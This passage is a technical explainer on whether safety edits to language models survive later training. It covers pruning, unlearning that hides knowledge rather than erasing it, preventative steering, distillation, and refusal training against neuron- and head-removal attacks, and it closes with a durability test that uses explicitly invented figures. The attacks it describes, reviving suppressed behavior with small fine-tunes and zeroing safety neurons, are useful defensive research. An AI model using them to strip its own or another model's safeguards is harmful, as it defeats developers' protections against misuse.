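These scores overstate the recovery. When the researchers asked for a tool to generate fake reviews, the unpruned Llama model described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. The grader scored the answers 0.95 and 0.81, respectively. The researchers therefore had a second model rate from 1 to 10 how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. The median for the unpruned models was 9, and the pruned models received many more scores between 1 and 4. Pruning made the behavior harder to restore fully with 30 examples,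 but a larger training set might have closed the gap.

#### Knowledge that is hidden but not removed

One reason for fast relearning is that an edit can add something that opposes the behavior without removing what produces it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this in models that other researchers' fine-tuning methods had trained to forget facts about celebrities. For each neuron, they calculated

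**influence = activation × slope of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation**

A positive influence supports the correct answer and a negative one opposes it. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influences, but in most of the models, the negative influences grew much more than the positive ones shrank. The researchers call the neurons with new negative influence *spurious unlearning neurons*. They appeared mainly in the parts of attention that compute queries and keys, where they can stop a head from connecting the relevant tokens.

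Yang and colleagues checked whether the forgotten facts came back by training each model on 10 or 30 percent of them and testing it on the rest. In a separate test, they trained it on 1,000 ordinary instructions. They tried three learning rates each time and reported the highest recovery. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B, which answered 91.9 percent of the questions correctly before it was trained to forget the facts.

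| How the model was made to forget | Accuracy after training on 10% of the facts | After training on 30% | After 1,000 ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| Gradient difference with a penalty on new opposition | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted answers badly and other answers well. RMU scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted material, and NPO uses the unwanted answers as examples of what to avoid.

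The researchers tested only questions that the model had got wrong after forgetting, so every score started at zero. But each question had three options, so a model that guessed again would get about a third right. The high scores after training on related facts therefore suggest real recovery, while the scores in the last column don't, because none is above a third. In a second test, on TOFU's invented authors, ordinary instructions also brought back little. For gradient difference, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose only from 19.3 to 21.0 percent. Many of the percentages in the celebrity test also seem to come from a few dozen questions or fewer (52.6 percent is 10 out of 19), so small differences mean little.

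The last row of the table shows Yang and colleagues' own remedy, which penalizes changes in the influence of neurons that oppose the correct answer at each training step, so that forgetting comes mainly from weakening the neurons that support that answer. The penalty also helped in Qwen 2.5 3B, where accuracy after training on 30 percent of the facts was 29.4 percent with it and 42.9 percent without it. On TOFU, the overlap with the correct answers still rose from 17.8 to 37.5 percent, so some of the knowledge was recoverable.

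The researchers also compared the scores of the correct answer and a random wrong answer at each layer of the model. After unlearning with gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher only about 20 percent of the time in some later layers, far below the 50 percent expected by chance. With the penalty, the rate was close to chance. The neuron gates in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* also pushed accuracy below chance, so they may hide knowledge in the same way.

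The distinction matters for negative clamps and reversed heads, because training may only have to weaken the added opposition to bring the behavior back.

#### An edit that survived training

The effects of pruning lasted better when the later training did not directly teach the suppressed behavior. Models that learn to give bad advice on one subject sometimes become harmful on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent this by pruning before the harmful training.

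The researchers first fine-tuned models on bad advice about a single subject (medicine, extreme sports or finance). They used these models' answers to score the weights, pruned the highest-scoring ones from a fresh copy of the model, and then fine-tuned the pruned copy on the bad advice. The pruned model learned to give bad advice on that subject as well as an unpruned one did, even on the examples used for pruning, but it gave far fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, when asked how to make a quick buck, an unpruned model trained on the extreme sports advice suggested selling counterfeit goods with fake reviews, while the pruned one suggested buying cheap items and reselling them.

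The reduction appeared for every model and subject tested. Weights chosen using one subject often worked for another, while removing random weights had no effect. Pruning the weights that support harmful responses to direct requests helped only occasionally. The edit also had harmful side effects in some cases. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B became significantly worse at coding after the researchers pruned the weights chosen using extreme sports.

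The result probably differs from the 30-example experiment because the two kinds of training reward different things. Training on compliant answers to harmful requests directly rewards the suppressed behavior. Training on bad medical advice rewards giving such advice, and the wider harm is a side effect that the model can lose without doing worse on its training data. An edit may therefore withstand training that would revive a behavior only indirectly, but fail against someone who deliberately tries to revive it.

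Exact zeros can also reveal where a model was edited. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the positions of the zeros to revive removed concepts in image-generating models without any training. They propose filling those positions with small Gaussian noise instead of zeros.

### Four remedies for different losses

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a change more durable, but they protect against different things.

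| Remedy | Loss it addresses | What researchers tested it against |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune only the selected neurons | Someone leaves out the hook | Sycophancy tests, with no further training |
| Add a vector for the unwanted trait during training | The developer's own training teaches the trait | Training data that shows the trait |
| Train another model to imitate the suppressed one | Training brings the behavior back | Up to 500 steps of relearning |
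| Train refusal with safety components switched off | Someone removes those components | New pruning attacks and jailbreaks |

#### Tuning only the selected neurons

A developer can use the ranking of components to decide what to train instead of what to remove. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, did this to reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features to recognize sycophantic answers, then traced its strongest weights back to about 3 percent of the MLP neurons in the selected layers. They then fine-tuned only these neurons by setting the gradients of all others to zero.

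The table shows how often each model preferred a sycophantic answer to a neutral one.

| Subject of the questions | Gemma 2 2B, before | After | Gemma 2 9B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

Sycophancy fell on two subjects and rose on the third. The smaller model's scores of about 50 percent are also ambiguous, because a model could score 50 percent either by ignoring the user's opinion or by picking answers at random. On a separate test, both models became slightly more likely to accept delusional statements.

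The result is an ordinary set of weights, so the change doesn't depend on a hook that could be lost. But the restriction on which neurons can change applies only during the developer's training. Someone else can later fine-tune every weight, including the ones the developer adjusted, and the study did not test what happens then.

#### Adding the unwanted trait during training

*Preventative steering* protects a model from learning an unwanted trait that its training might teach. Surprisingly, it works by pushing the model toward that trait during training.

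*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes the procedure, which follows a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues:

1. Ask the model questions under two instructions, one to show the trait ("You are an evil assistant") and one to be helpful.
2. Have a judge score how strongly each answer shows the trait from 0 to 100. Keep the pairs in which the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
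3. Average the activations over each answer and subtract the average for the helpful answers from the average for the others. The result is a vector for the trait.
4. Add this vector to the residual stream at one layer throughout fine-tuning, without changing it. Train adapters on the rest of the model.
5. Remove the vector when training ends.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector already supplies the shift needed to fit the training data, so the weights don't have to learn it. Suppose fitting the data requires a trait level of 5 and the model starts at 0. Without the vector, training changes the weights until they supply all 5. If the vector supplies 4, the weights need to supply only 1, and the model has a trait level of 1 once the vector is removed.

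The developer has to know which trait to expect and has to control the training. If someone else fine-tunes the finished model without the vector, nothing supplies the shift, so the weights can learn all of it. The developer also needs to check the effect on refusal. Steering a model while it runs can weaken its refusals even when the vector is unrelated to refusal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that earlier work recommended the preventative version without testing for this.

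#### Distilling the suppressed model

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues used distillation to slow relearning (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025).

They first showed that a model can be trained to give the desired outputs and still quickly relearn what was suppressed. They trained one language model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model. When they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A student model trained from random weights on the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model.

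The two students behaved alike before the Korean training, so no test of their answers could have distinguished them, but their weights differed. The student that had previously learned Korean still had most of what it needed to use the language, while nothing in the other student's training had led it to develop this.

In practice, developers don't have a teacher trained without the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with ordinary unlearning methods, and used the resulting model to train a randomly initialized student. The student again relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model, and in some cases almost as slowly as the model trained only on English. The same was true for models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The method worked less well when the teacher performed poorly on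 the skills it was supposed to keep. One teacher scored only 62 percent on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 percent for a better one, and its student relearned multiplication and division faster.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

**new weight = (1 − α) · suppressed weight + α · β · random noise**

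Here α sets how much of the original weight to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 and a noise value of 1 give 0.8 + 0.06 = 0.86. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it is completely random. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. An α of 0.2 was enough to help noticeably in the language experiment, but the arithmetic experiment required at least 0.55.

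At its strongest setting, this method made the model as resistant to relearning as retraining on filtered data did, and used 60 to 80 percent as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B with an α of 0.25 and tested it on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. It slowed relearning in both subjects, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

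In these experiments, fine-tuning had suppressed the unwanted behavior in all the teachers. Distillation should also work when a developer has removed or scaled down a teacher's heads or features, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, but this has yet to be tested. If it works, developers could also use it with conditional gates, which can't be multiplied into the weights. The gate would keep running in the teacher, and the student would learn the gated behavior in its own weights.

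#### Training refusal to survive missing components

Some developers want to protect refusal from people who remove the components behind it. The training methods for this deliberately make refusal redundant.

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, first find the MLP neurons whose activations best distinguish harmful from harmless requests. During training on harmful requests, they set these neurons to zero for the first 50 tokens of the response and train the model to refuse anyway. The masked neurons can't help with the refusal, so other parts of the model have to learn it. On harmless requests, nothing is masked, and the model learns to match the answers of its original version. The objective is

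**5 · refusal loss with neurons masked + 0.5 · KL divergence from the original model on harmless requests**

The researchers trained ten models on 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then attacked them by zeroing safety neurons. They selected these neurons again after training, because an attacker could do the same. The table shows how many of 313 attacks succeeded in five of the models, and those models' accuracy on school mathematics.

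| Model | Successful attacks, original | Successful attacks, trained with masks | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, trained with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 261 | 1 | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 1 | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 210 | 30 | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 279 | 35 | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 270 | 44 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The training also worked against another attack, which chooses neurons differently and removes 1 percent of the candidates in each of five rounds. On one set of harmful requests, this attack normally succeeds about 96 percent of the time, but it succeeded at most 6 percent against four models trained with masks.

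Some of the attacks may have failed because the pruned model could no longer write properly, since nonsense counts as a safe response. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, harmful responses stayed below 6 percent no matter how many neurons the researchers removed, but every response was unusable once they had removed 10 percent of the neurons. That is still a good outcome for a developer who wants to prevent misuse.

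Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, use a simpler version for attention heads that doesn't involve looking for safety heads. While training the model to refuse 256 harmful requests, they switch off each head with a probability of 50 percent and double the output of the remaining heads, which keeps the average output the same. All heads stay on during training on ordinary requests.

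After this training, removing the most important safety heads increased the models' harmfulness much more gradually. The models also became more resistant to jailbreaks. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 100 percent to 1.3 percent on Llama 3 and 21 percent on Qwen 2. Llama 3 also refused slightly fewer harmless but alarming-sounding requests (60.2 percent, down from 62.6), so it had not become more cautious in general.

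Neither method has been shown to withstand further training. Ying and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who retrain the model, and Huang and colleagues tested only head removal and jailbreaks. Spreading refusal over more components doesn't reduce their gradients to zero, so training the model to comply can update all of them in the same step, each in a way that weakens refusal.

### A durability test

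A developer can measure how long an edit lasts by trying to undo it. The test needs an untreated model as a baseline, because the edit is only useful if undoing it takes more data or more training than producing the behavior in the original model. It should cover the following:

1. **Data.** Train separate copies on three kinds of data: examples of the suppressed behavior, ordinary instructions, and material on a related subject. Thirty harmful examples and 1,000 ordinary instructions are reasonable starting points, since both have revealed differences between models. Test on examples that were not in the training data, or the result will show only that the model can learn new answers.
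2. **Training steps.** Measure the behavior before training and at several points along the way, such as 10, 40, 100 and 500 steps. Lee and colleagues found that some methods held up for 40 steps and failed by 500. Use several learning rates and report the one that restores the behavior most, because a rate that is too low makes any edit look durable.
3. **Baselines.** Give the untreated model exactly the same training. If possible, include a model that never learned the behavior, which shows how slow relearning could be at best. Add the usual random control.
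4. **The route back.** Repeat the training with the edited weights held in place. If the edit uses a hook, test the trained model with the hook on and off.
5. **Quality.** Have a person or a capable model judge whether the restored answers are actually useful, and measure general ability too.

These invented results show how to read the test. Each number is the share of harmful requests that the model answers usefully.

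| Invented example | Before training | After 40 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Edited model | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Edited model, edited weights held in place | 5% | 35% | 88% |
| Student of the edited model | 5% | 15% | 45% |

Before training, the edit looks successful. After 40 steps, the edited model has almost no advantage over the untreated model, and after 500 it has none. Holding the edited weights in place slows the behavior's return at first. Much of the early recovery therefore came from those weights growing back. By 500 steps, other parts of the model have rebuilt the behavior, and holding the weights makes little difference. Only the distilled student is still well below the baseline, at 45 percent, which is too high to call the behavior gone.
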